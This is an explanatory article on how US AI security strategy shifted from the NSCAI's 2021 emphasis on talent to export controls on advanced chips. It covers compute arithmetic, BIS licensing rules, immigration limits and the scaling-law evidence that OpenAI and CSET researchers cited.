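# How computing power replaced talent as the main instrument of US AI security strategy

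## The inputs to AI and the government's means of acting on them

US AI security strategy is the set of laws, rules and spending programmes that the United States government uses to try to stay ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), above all China, and to keep the technology from strengthening their armed forces. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, named skilled people as the scarcest input to AI. Nineteen months later the government's strongest AI measure was a set of export controls on advanced computer chips, and chips have remained central to the strategy since. The reasons lie partly in how developers build AI systems and partly in what American law lets a president do without Congress.

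### What goes into an AI system

Nearly all current AI is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written out by engineers. In a 2020 paper for CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan summarized it for policymakers: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the "AI triad", and used OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as an example. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, and set it to predict the next word. Then they ran it on high-performance computers for days while the predictions improved.

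The triad doesn't list people separately because all three of its inputs depend on them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments can act on AI through hardware, human capital is needed to produce the data, algorithms and chips, and to run the training. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most leading models today, had roughly the same data and computing power as earlier researchers but added a new idea. In the policy debate, "talent" covers the researchers and engineers who have such ideas, as well as the visas, schooling and fellowships that attract or train them.

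"Compute" is the computing power that developers spend on training or running AI systems. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation: one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A total in FLOP gives the size of a job, and FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip. Simple multiplication connects them:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

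A developer with 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With 5,000 of the same chips, this computation takes 180 days. With chips a tenth as fast, the developer needs 100,000 of them to finish in 90 days, plus the electricity and wiring to run them. A chip ban can limit the number and speed of a developer's chips. It does not directly affect algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance requires, and a good research team can reduce the total compute needed.

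Training is the process of building a model, and inference is running a finished one, such as when a chatbot answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training in two stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, which takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

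Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a chatbot, but chatbots answer a great many questions. By 2024 most AI compute went to inference, the running of trained models; Amazon's cloud business had put inference at 90 percent of its own workload. The share of compute going to inference has since grown. Until about 2024 models improved mainly because developers used more compute and data in pre-training. This fit scaling laws, which describe the measured fall in a model's prediction error as compute, data and model size grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since January 2025 more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more compute at the time of use. A country short of chips may therefore be able to train a good model but struggle to offer it to many users.

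### Building supply and denying it

A government can try to increase its own supply of an input or to keep a rival from getting it. The US has tried both with every input.

| Input | Building supply at home | Denying supply to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Subsidies for chip factories; public computing facilities for researchers | Export licences for chips and chipmaking equipment; limits on renting chips over the internet |
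| Algorithms | Research grants | Export licences for software and technology; limits on access to finished models |
| Data | Open government datasets | Limits on selling bulk personal data to China |
| Talent | Visas, green cards, education, fellowships | Licences for Americans who help Chinese chip factories |

The government's largest investment in expanding the inputs to AI has been about $50 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A much smaller programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives academics access to computing power. It is partly a talent measure, because universities have fallen so far behind industry in computing power that many professors have left for companies, where they train fewer doctoral students.

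A government can deny a rival some inputs more easily than others. Advanced chips are easier to control than published algorithms, because each chip can go to only one buyer and very few factories make them, while anyone who can read a paper can use the algorithm in it. Finished models fall somewhere in between, since a company can keep one on its own servers and choose its customers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank analysis, reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI developer. Skilled people can be hard to deny to a rival that educates its own, but the October 2022 controls restricted some of them by requiring "U.S. persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

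Building is expensive and slow; a doctorate takes about five years, and a chip factory takes several. Denial costs the Treasury little, but American firms lose customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, licensing policy before 2018 let chip companies sell a range of products in China, which brought them revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Cutting off those sales gives Chinese firms a stronger reason to make the chips themselves, a drawback that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists alongside increased geopolitical tension. Fergusson and Kerr (2021) write in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that Congress and the executive branch have dealt for decades with the problem of balancing security and export competitiveness.

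### How an export control works

An export control usually requires the seller to apply for a licence rather than forbidding the sale outright. The government decides in advance how favourably it will review applications. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce must establish the licensing procedure, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code and a reason for control. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on that reason and on the destination, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. In its October 2022 rule, BIS (2022) created entry 3A090 for chips above certain performance thresholds and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and required a licence to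 send either to China. BIS expected the rule as a whole to add 1,700 licence applications a year.

Officials judge licence applications under a review policy. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its merits. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that some lawyers regard the presumption as a ban in practice. A change of review policy can therefore allow or block a trade without any change to the licence requirement. BIS made such a change in January 2026 for the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American designer Nvidia.

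BIS can also restrict exports to specific buyers through the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on it, sometimes even with goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations that it had put on the list between 2015 and 2021. It had listed four of them in February 2015 because the US government believed that their supercomputers were used for work on nuclear explosives.

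All this would achieve little if it stopped at the American border, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. It extends US controls to a foreign-made item when two conditions hold:

- The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
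- The seller knows that the item is going to a destination, a buyer or a use that the rule covers.

Chip factories around the world rely on American machines and design software, so the first condition catches nearly every advanced chip.

BIS can act quickly, without publishing a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now requires a licence. Nvidia and its competitor AMD disclosed that they had received such letters some weeks before the October 2022 controls came out. When asked about the letters at a public briefing, Thea D. Rozman Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, declined to comment on whether BIS had sent any (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

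### Who can act alone

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress delegated much of its power over exports to the executive branch in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It passed the law as part of that year's defence authorisation act, which also created the NSCAI.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, and people it harms can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted export controls from both the comment process and these court challenges. In the U.S. Code section on procedure, Congress kept only a right to advance notice. The President must notify one Senate and one House committee of proposed amendments to the export regulations and explain the reasons, but neither committee votes on the amendments.

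BIS can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Parts of the October 2022 controls applied from the day of their release, October 7, and the public had until December 12 to comment. The 2018 act does require a comment period for "emerging and foundational" technologies, but BIS explained that it had not used this slower process for chipmaking equipment because the need was urgent.

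In November 2026, BIS again put a rule into effect without first taking public comment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, took effect on the day of publication. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, with drafting the text. (Under a presidential order, official texts use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase is not a claim about capability.) Congress could take back some of this power. One pending bill, H.R. 6875, would bar licences for certain chips to China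 unless Congress approved each one by law.

Immigration is different because no agency can raise the main limits by rule. Congress has fixed the number of green cards, which give permanent residence, at about 140,000 a year for workers and their families, with a general limit of 7 percent for the natives of any one country. It has also capped new H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, at 85,000 a year for most private employers. Members of both parties have proposed changes, which must pass both chambers. In July 2026 the Indian news agency IANS reported, in *US bill revives green card pathway for H-1B visa holders*, on a Democratic senator's renewed attempt to open permanent residence to millions of long-term residents. In October 2026 its *US bill seeks to replace H-1B visa system* described a Republican plan to favour highly skilled and better-paid workers and sharply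 restrict family immigration.

The executive has some discretion of its own. It can interpret the criteria generously for visas without a cap, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, but it has more discretion to restrict immigration. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the administration renewed a $100,000 entry fee for H-1B workers after a court had blocked it.

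Funding research grants and chip factories also requires Congress, because only Congress can appropriate money. The actions a president can take quickly and without a vote are mostly restrictions, such as blocking chip sales to foreign buyers or preventing American employers from hiring foreign engineers.

### Sequence of events, 2018 to November 2026

- **August 13, 2018:** President Trump signs the Export Control Reform Act.
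- **March 2021:** The NSCAI publishes its final report.
- **August 9, 2022:** President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act.
- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases the October 2022 controls.
- **November 30, 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **October 17, 2023:** BIS revises the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on chips and model weights worldwide.
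- **January 20, 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 19, 2025:** President Trump orders a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
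- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese companies' units abroad need licences, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
- **November 19, 2026:** The rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

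## The 2021 National Security Commission report, which put talent first

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its final report to Congress and the President in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other 13 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters on subjects from autonomous weapons to patents. Separate "blueprints for action" give detailed steps, sometimes including the exact words Congress should change in a statute.

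### Talent at the top of the stack

In NSCAI's introductory chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners described AI as a "stack" of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, and the integration of these into a working system. They cited a 2018 paper for the idea, whose lead author, Andrew Moore, sat on the commission. They called data "critical for most AI systems" and hardware the source of computing power, but explicitly ranked only talent, calling it "the most essential requirement" because people create and manage everything else in the stack. Buchanan had left people out of his triad for much the same reason.

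In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described a competition for data, computing power and "the holy grail: the rare talent to make AI ...". Five months earlier, in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), they had named computing, data and talent as the fields of competition without ranking them. The final report settled the order by proposing a strategy with four pillars, quoted in CSET's summary, that placed winning the competition for AI talent before promoting innovation and protecting American advantages.

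Even if every input to AI depends on people, people may not be what a country most lacks. Fifty good researchers without chips cannot train a large model. To justify putting talent first, the commission also had to show that people were scarce. Its main figures, in NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, were that American employers had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs in 2020, while universities produced 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. That is decent evidence of a shortage of programmers, but weaker evidence about the few people who make AI breakthroughs, because the figures cover all of computing.

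### The shortage inside government

Schmidt and Work used their strongest language about the government's own staff, calling the "human deficit" the "single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. Their concern was adoption, because a defence department whose staff cannot tell a good AI product from a bad one will buy badly, even if the country has many brilliant researchers.

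The NSCAI found that low pay, slow recruitment and even slower security clearances made hiring harder, but that technical people stayed away mainly because they expected, often rightly, that a government job would not let them do meaningful work with modern computing tools. The commissioners also rejected the view that agencies should manage projects and data themselves and contract out all development, arguing that an agency that does this eventually loses the ability to judge what its contractors are selling.

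They proposed three new bodies:

- A Digital Corps in each department that needed one, with its own career paths and promotion rules, on the model of the Army Medical Corps.
- A civilian National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year.
- A United States Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university on the model of the five military academies, to train civilians for government service.

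The commission proposed the academy because it believed the government could not "recruit its way out" of the deficit when too few people in the country had the skills. If the Pentagon hired more of them, it would only move them from one American employer to another.

### The national supply of researchers

The commission treated the national shortage separately, in Chapter 10. It wanted to train more Americans and to admit and keep more foreigners.

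For training, NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* called for a second National Defense Education Act. Congress had passed the original in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to pay for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science and languages. The commission credited that law with helping to win the space race and pointed out that college enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. (The baby boom generation reached college age in the same decade, so the law cannot claim the whole rise.)

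The new act would have created 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in STEM over five years. Students would have received full tuition, room and board, with a yearly stipend of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for doctoral students. The commission set the doctoral stipend high to stop good American graduates from going straight into industry. It put the cost of these 30,500 places at $7.2 billion over five years, or about $236,000 each. The funding table in NSCAI's *Appendix E* lists a one-time appropriation of $8.2 billion for the whole act, which also covered after-school and summer programmes and teacher training.

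These were general science scholarships rather than AI scholarships, partly because few universities offered AI as an undergraduate major. They would also have been slow to produce researchers. A student who began a doctorate on one of the fellowships in 2022 would have finished in about 2027, two years after the commission's 2025 target for making the armed forces "AI-ready".

Immigration could work faster, because another country had already paid for much of the immigrants' training. The commission asked Congress to pass a National Security Immigration Act and asked the executive branch to make several changes that needed no new law.

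| Proposal | What would change | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Green cards for STEM doctorates | Permanent residence, outside all caps, for graduates of accredited American universities with a job offer in the field and no security risk | Congress |
| Employment-based green cards | Annual number rises from 140,000 to 280,000 | Congress |
| New visas | One for entrepreneurs and one for people in emerging technologies | Congress |
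| O-1 visa for extraordinary ability | Broader criteria that count achievements in industry, and a lower threshold than three criteria out of eight | Immigration service |
| International Entrepreneur Rule | Priority for founders of companies in AI and similar fields | President and immigration service |
| Unused green cards | Reissue of numbers lost to bureaucratic error, more than 326,000 by 2009 | Departments of State and Homeland Security, or Congress if they lacked the authority |

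Doubling the 140,000 green cards would have added fewer than 140,000 workers, because fewer than half of the cards went to the workers themselves. Even so, the NSCAI expected the change to help considerably. People waiting for a green card cannot easily change jobs or bargain over pay, which makes an American career less attractive to those with the most options.

The commission called the plan for doctoral graduates "admittedly bold" but noted that both parties had supported similar ideas. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would have exempted foreign graduates with American STEM master's degrees or doctorates from the green card caps. That bill never became law, and Congress has not enacted the commission's own immigration programme either.

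### Drawing talent away from rivals

The commission wanted immigrants partly for what they could do in the United States and partly to keep China from having them. It called AI talent a "critical and limited resource" and said the country should gain "a decisive majority" of it. Its proposals were meant to attract people to the United States and, "just as important, away from competing countries". It expected that offering green cards to doctoral graduates would "force China into a dilemma on their domestic front". Presumably, Beijing would have to either let its best students go abroad and risk losing them, or keep them at home and forgo the training they would get there.

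The government later applied this same denial logic to chips, but it works differently on people. A researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston adds to the American supply of talent and reduces the Chinese supply, whereas an American company barred from selling a chip loses the sale. The researcher also has to want to come, so a government can deny a rival talent in this way only if its country is the more attractive place to live and work.

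Chinese students already in the country offered less room for gains than the language implies. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* reported that 85 to 90 percent of China's top doctoral students at American universities stayed after graduating, so green cards could have raised that share by 10 to 15 percentage points at most. A larger effect would have had to come from students who would otherwise never have applied, or from graduates who stayed for a few years and then left because they could not get permanent residence.

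The commission combined this openness with screening. It wanted special visa reviews for advanced students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence research institutions, and wanted anyone recruiting Americans for a foreign government's talent programme to register as a foreign agent. But it opposed a general break with Chinese science. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commission thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology.

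### Forty billion dollars for research

Schmidt and Work recommended $40 billion to "expand and democratize" federal research and development in AI, and called it a "modest down payment". The sum appears to combine two annual targets. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission proposed doubling non-defence spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the Department of Defense to spend $8 billion a year by 2025, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported. Working backwards from $32 billion, the doubling implies $16 billion in 2025, $8 billion in 2024, $4 billion in 2023 and $2 billion in 2022, so most of the money would have come in the last two years. (Actual non-defence spending in 2025 was about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.)

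Part of the money would have gone through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, whose budget would have risen from $1 billion in 2022 to $20 billion in 2026. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* (2021) described the foundation as a sister agency to the National Science Foundation that would take bigger risks on ideas and people and move inventions from the laboratory to the market.

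As part of its research programme, the commission also sought to widen access to computing power within America. It proposed a National AI Research Infrastructure that would give researchers across the country cloud computing, large open datasets and places to test their systems. Schmidt and Work worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, because the need for computing power and data was "soaring at the cutting edge".

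The commission's spending proposals understate the priority it gave talent, which would rank last on spending alone. It proposed $7.2 billion over five years for scholarships and fellowships, against $40 billion a year for research. But much of a research budget pays the salaries of researchers and graduate students, and a green card costs the Treasury very little.

### Chips and the dependence on Taiwan

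Schmidt and Work wrote that "microelectronics power all AI" and that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips. They warned that a single plant produced the vast majority of those chips, and that only 110 miles of water separated it from China. The plant was in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A recent shortage of ordinary chips had cost one American car company an estimated $2.5 billion, and a deliberate blockage would cost far more.

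The commission's chairs thought reviving American chip production would take perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives. Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, reviewed the semiconductor proposals and highlighted two of them, a 40 percent refundable tax credit for investment in domestic chip manufacturing and at least $15 billion in subsidies for several factories. Under the credit, a company that spent $10 billion on a qualifying factory would get $4 billion back, even if it owed less than that in tax. The commission wanted several advanced factories in the country so that losing one would not stop supply.

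The commission also set a target of staying "at least two generations ahead" of China in state-of-the-art microelectronics. Each generation of the manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area, and the industry labels it with a smaller number of nanometres (nm). To keep the lead, the commission recommended both speeding up US progress and slowing China's.

### Limits on chipmaking equipment

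To slow China, the commission chose the machines that make chips. China bought more of this equipment abroad than any other country, 29 percent of the world's imports between 2014 and 2018, and had no leading manufacturer of its own. In NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commission concentrated on photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It named two kinds of machine:

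- **Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines** were the only ones that could mass-produce chips at 5 nm.
- **Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines**, an older kind, could mass-produce chips at 28 nm, and the better models could go below 16 nm.

The commission wanted a presumption of denial for sales to China of EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines, and of specialised components for EUV machines. Blocking EUV would keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips, while blocking ArF immersion would also hurt China's existing production of fairly advanced chips. Its factories would struggle to repair the machines they already had.

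The United States could not restrict these exports alone because key equipment came from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan, as Reuters reported in The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The commission therefore asked the State and Commerce departments to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt the same licensing policy. In 2019, the United States had already pressed the Dutch to block the sale of an EUV machine to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the contract expired before ASML delivered it.

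The proposals for finished chips were much milder. The NSCAI warned that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would probably do substantial damage to American chip companies and could make the country less competitive overall. For AI chips above a high performance threshold, it asked only that sellers certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and that they report their sales in China to BIS every quarter, with quantities and buyers. The commission conceded that such rules would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. Under its plan, a Chinese company could have kept buying the best American AI chips to train commercial models.

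### Why the commission treated chips mainly as a supply problem

The commissioners' concern about chips was that if China blockaded or seized Taiwan, American weapons programmes and companies would lose their source of advanced processors. Only factories elsewhere would help, because restrictions on Chinese buyers would not restore the American supply.

The commissioners also knew that computing power had driven machine learning. The NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* lists it, along with abundant data and more mature algorithms, as one of three developments that had made AI ready for wide use. But the same passage describes powerful computing as "widely available". If anyone can rent computing power, it does not look like the scarce input, or like something a government could easily withhold.

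The commission's forecast of AI research also supported putting talent first. It expected the next decade to bring hybrid methods, better common-sense reasoning, closer teamwork between people and machines, and training techniques that needed less computation. It cited the paper on GPT-3 as a breakthrough few people would have predicted five years earlier, but did not conclude that much larger models of the same kind would keep improving. If progress comes mainly from new methods, the people who invent them are the scarce resource, but chips matter more than the commission allowed if progress comes mainly from larger training runs.

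The commission also favored restraint because of the cost to American industry. In a draft executive order, it wrote that export controls "cannot supplant investment and innovation" and could slow competitors but not stop them. Each new control would have to target a choke point where it hurt the rival's military capabilities more than American industry, take account of how soon the rival could build a substitute, and have the support of allies that could supply the same goods. Lithography machines suited these conditions well, but general-purpose chips did not because American companies sold so many of them in China.

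The commission also had little confidence in the agencies that would write the rules. The 2018 export control law had told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control, but by March 2021 the department had not named one. Its technical advisory committee had not met between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission wanted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to consult that committee before issuing any such control, so that industry and academics could point out mistakes.

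Still, the commissioners thought export controls on specific hardware could constrain a competitor's military uses of AI, while controls on algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widely available. The argument for hardware controls applies to both AI chips and the machines that make them, and BIS quoted the commission's report when it restricted both in October 2022.

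## The case for computing power, 2018 to 2021

Several researchers outside government had been arguing for years that powerful computing was becoming scarce when the NSCAI described it as widely available. They thought that the compute behind leading AI systems was growing so fast that few developers could afford it, and that the United States and a handful of allies controlled the factories and machines that produced the chips. The evidence about how AI improves came mostly from OpenAI, and researchers at CSET made most of the arguments about what a government could do with that evidence.

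### The growth of training compute

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was roughly a tenfold increase each year and more than a 300,000-fold increase in all. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the total increase would have been sevenfold.

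Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They explain their method in an appendix to the main text, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the running time, and assumed that the chips reached about a third of that speed. AlexNet, the image-recognition system at the start of the series, ran on two chips for five or six days:

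2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

"AI and Compute" attributed most of the growth in training compute to researchers who found ways to run more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and less of it to faster chips. It also called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and new algorithms, which is a good reason to measure it but doesn't make it the main cause of progress. The systems in the analysis were chosen because they used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes only the most compute-intensive work. An appendix listed important results that had used very little compute. The paper that introduced the transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days,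 less than a ten-thousandth of what the largest runs were using by 2018. This suggests that a good idea could still matter more than a large amount of compute.

Amodei and Hernandez did not propose export controls. In a later addendum, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were beginning to need too much computing power to do cheaply.

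### The scaling law

Growth in compute matters only if models improve as a result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured that improvement in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They tested how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

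Their measure of error was the "loss". For each token, they took the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next, and computed the negative of its logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. When the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for the budget, the loss falls with compute as

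L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. The constant depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how much extra compute is worth, since multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^−0.05.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
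| 2 | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 29.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.500 | 50% |

The last row comes from solving k^−0.05 = 1/2, which gives k = 2^20, or about a million. Under the formula, a model trained with one petaflop/s-day has a loss of 2.66, and one trained with ten has a loss of 2.37. That tenfold increase in compute raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from about 7 percent to just over 9 percent.

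A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would have a loss only 12 percent higher, which can look discouraging to anyone designing an export control. But to close that gap with hardware alone, the rival would need ten times as many chips of the same speed, or ten times as long to run the chips it had. If the leader's compute grew tenfold every year, as it did between 2012 and 2018, the rival would stay about a year behind, though better algorithms could shorten the delay.

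The measurements also gave evidence about how much skilled people could contribute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the detailed shape of a transformer hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss, so engineers had little to gain by adjusting it. But choosing a transformer did matter, because an older design, the LSTM, could not match it at predicting tokens late in a passage. The results therefore supported spending on scale once researchers had found a good design. They did not show how much the next good design would be worth.

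The scaling law concerns a model's error in predicting text, known as the loss. It gives no estimate of how much ten times the compute would improve a model's coding, its analysis of intelligence reports or its performance in a weapon. Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still needed to investigate whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful language tasks. They also warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability, which would make the law a poor guide to when a dangerous capability might appear.

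They had no theory of why the law held, and they expected it to fail eventually. Their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, so at least one had to fail by then, although they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, accordingly classes scaling laws as local empirical models, with slopes that can differ between experiments. The exponent has proved fairly stable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the studies and reports that nearly all find a value of about 0.05 when they fit this simple form. This does not establish whether capability kept improving with scale after 2020.

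### GPT-3 as evidence

OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, provided some evidence that lower error in predicting text was linked to useful ability. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the scaling study, and its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It could answer trivia questions, correct grammar, unscramble anagrams and translate, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. Buchanan reported in his CSET paper on the AI triad that 88 percent of readers found some of its writing convincingly human.

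Still, OpenAI had enlarged the model, the dataset and the computing budget together, as the scaling study recommended. GPT-3's success supported scaling up all three, but it could not show how much of the improvement came from compute alone.

GPT-3 also fell well short of the growth trend that advocates of compute often cited. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the end of OpenAI's series, used about 1,600 petaflop/s-days, if we take the reported 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet. GPT-3 came out more than two years later and used a little over twice as much, whereas two years at the earlier pace would have brought a more than hundredfold increase. Researchers who later counted more systems over a longer period put the doubling time at nearly six months. Daniels and Chang (2021) were right in *National Power After AI* that compute was growing, but their figure for the largest runs, a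 doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, was out of date when they published it in July 2021.

### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan's triad gave policymakers a list of what goes into AI. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article for Foreign Affairs, that they were paying attention to the wrong part of it. His reasoning, in the full text that the magazine Majalla republished, runs as follows:

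1. Competition in AI comes down to data, algorithms and computing power.
2. Policymakers concentrate on data and algorithms, and China does well in both. They treat computing power as a "boring commodity".
3. Progress in AI depends on fast-growing amounts of compute. Buchanan cited OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure and argued that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless without its computing power.
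4. Compute is becoming harder to produce. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years and had passed $20 billion, and some of the machines inside cost more than $100 million each.
5. The United States and its allies dominate production. China imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China, so Chinese companies supplied only about 8 percent of the country's chips.

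He concluded that the United States should consider spending more on research and development, and restricting exports of certain processors or the equipment that makes them.

The third step shows that compute is necessary, but so are data and algorithms. Compute stands out because of the American advantage described in the last two steps. A reader could accept that advantage, and the case for using it, and still think that new ideas would drive most future progress.

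Buchanan argued against an emphasis on data, as his subtitle, "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance", shows. He didn't compare compute with talent. He wrote about people in two places. He listed a lack of experienced engineers among the reasons China's earlier attempts to build a chip industry had fallen behind. He also wanted academic researchers to have access to compute so that they could "continue to train new experts", since few if any of them could have afforded to develop GPT-3. That proposal was close to the NSCAI's plan for a national research infrastructure. He made no argument against visas or fellowships, and the commission could have adopted everything in the article while keeping talent at the top of its list.

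Buchanan was also cautious about export controls. He thought they might have diminishing returns, because Chinese chipmakers could grow more easily without Western competition. He considered limits on manufacturing equipment the most promising option, since China was less likely to be able to build the equipment itself. He believed time to act was running out.

### Why the chip supply chain looked controllable

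Researchers at CSET worked out the supply-chain argument in more detail. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) started with cost. Training the leading systems of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cost between $5 million and $100 million, and OpenAI had spent nearly 30 percent of its 2017 budget on computation. Khan estimated that the most advanced chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, counting the cost of buying them and running them for three years. Chips designed specifically for AI were a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training AI systems.

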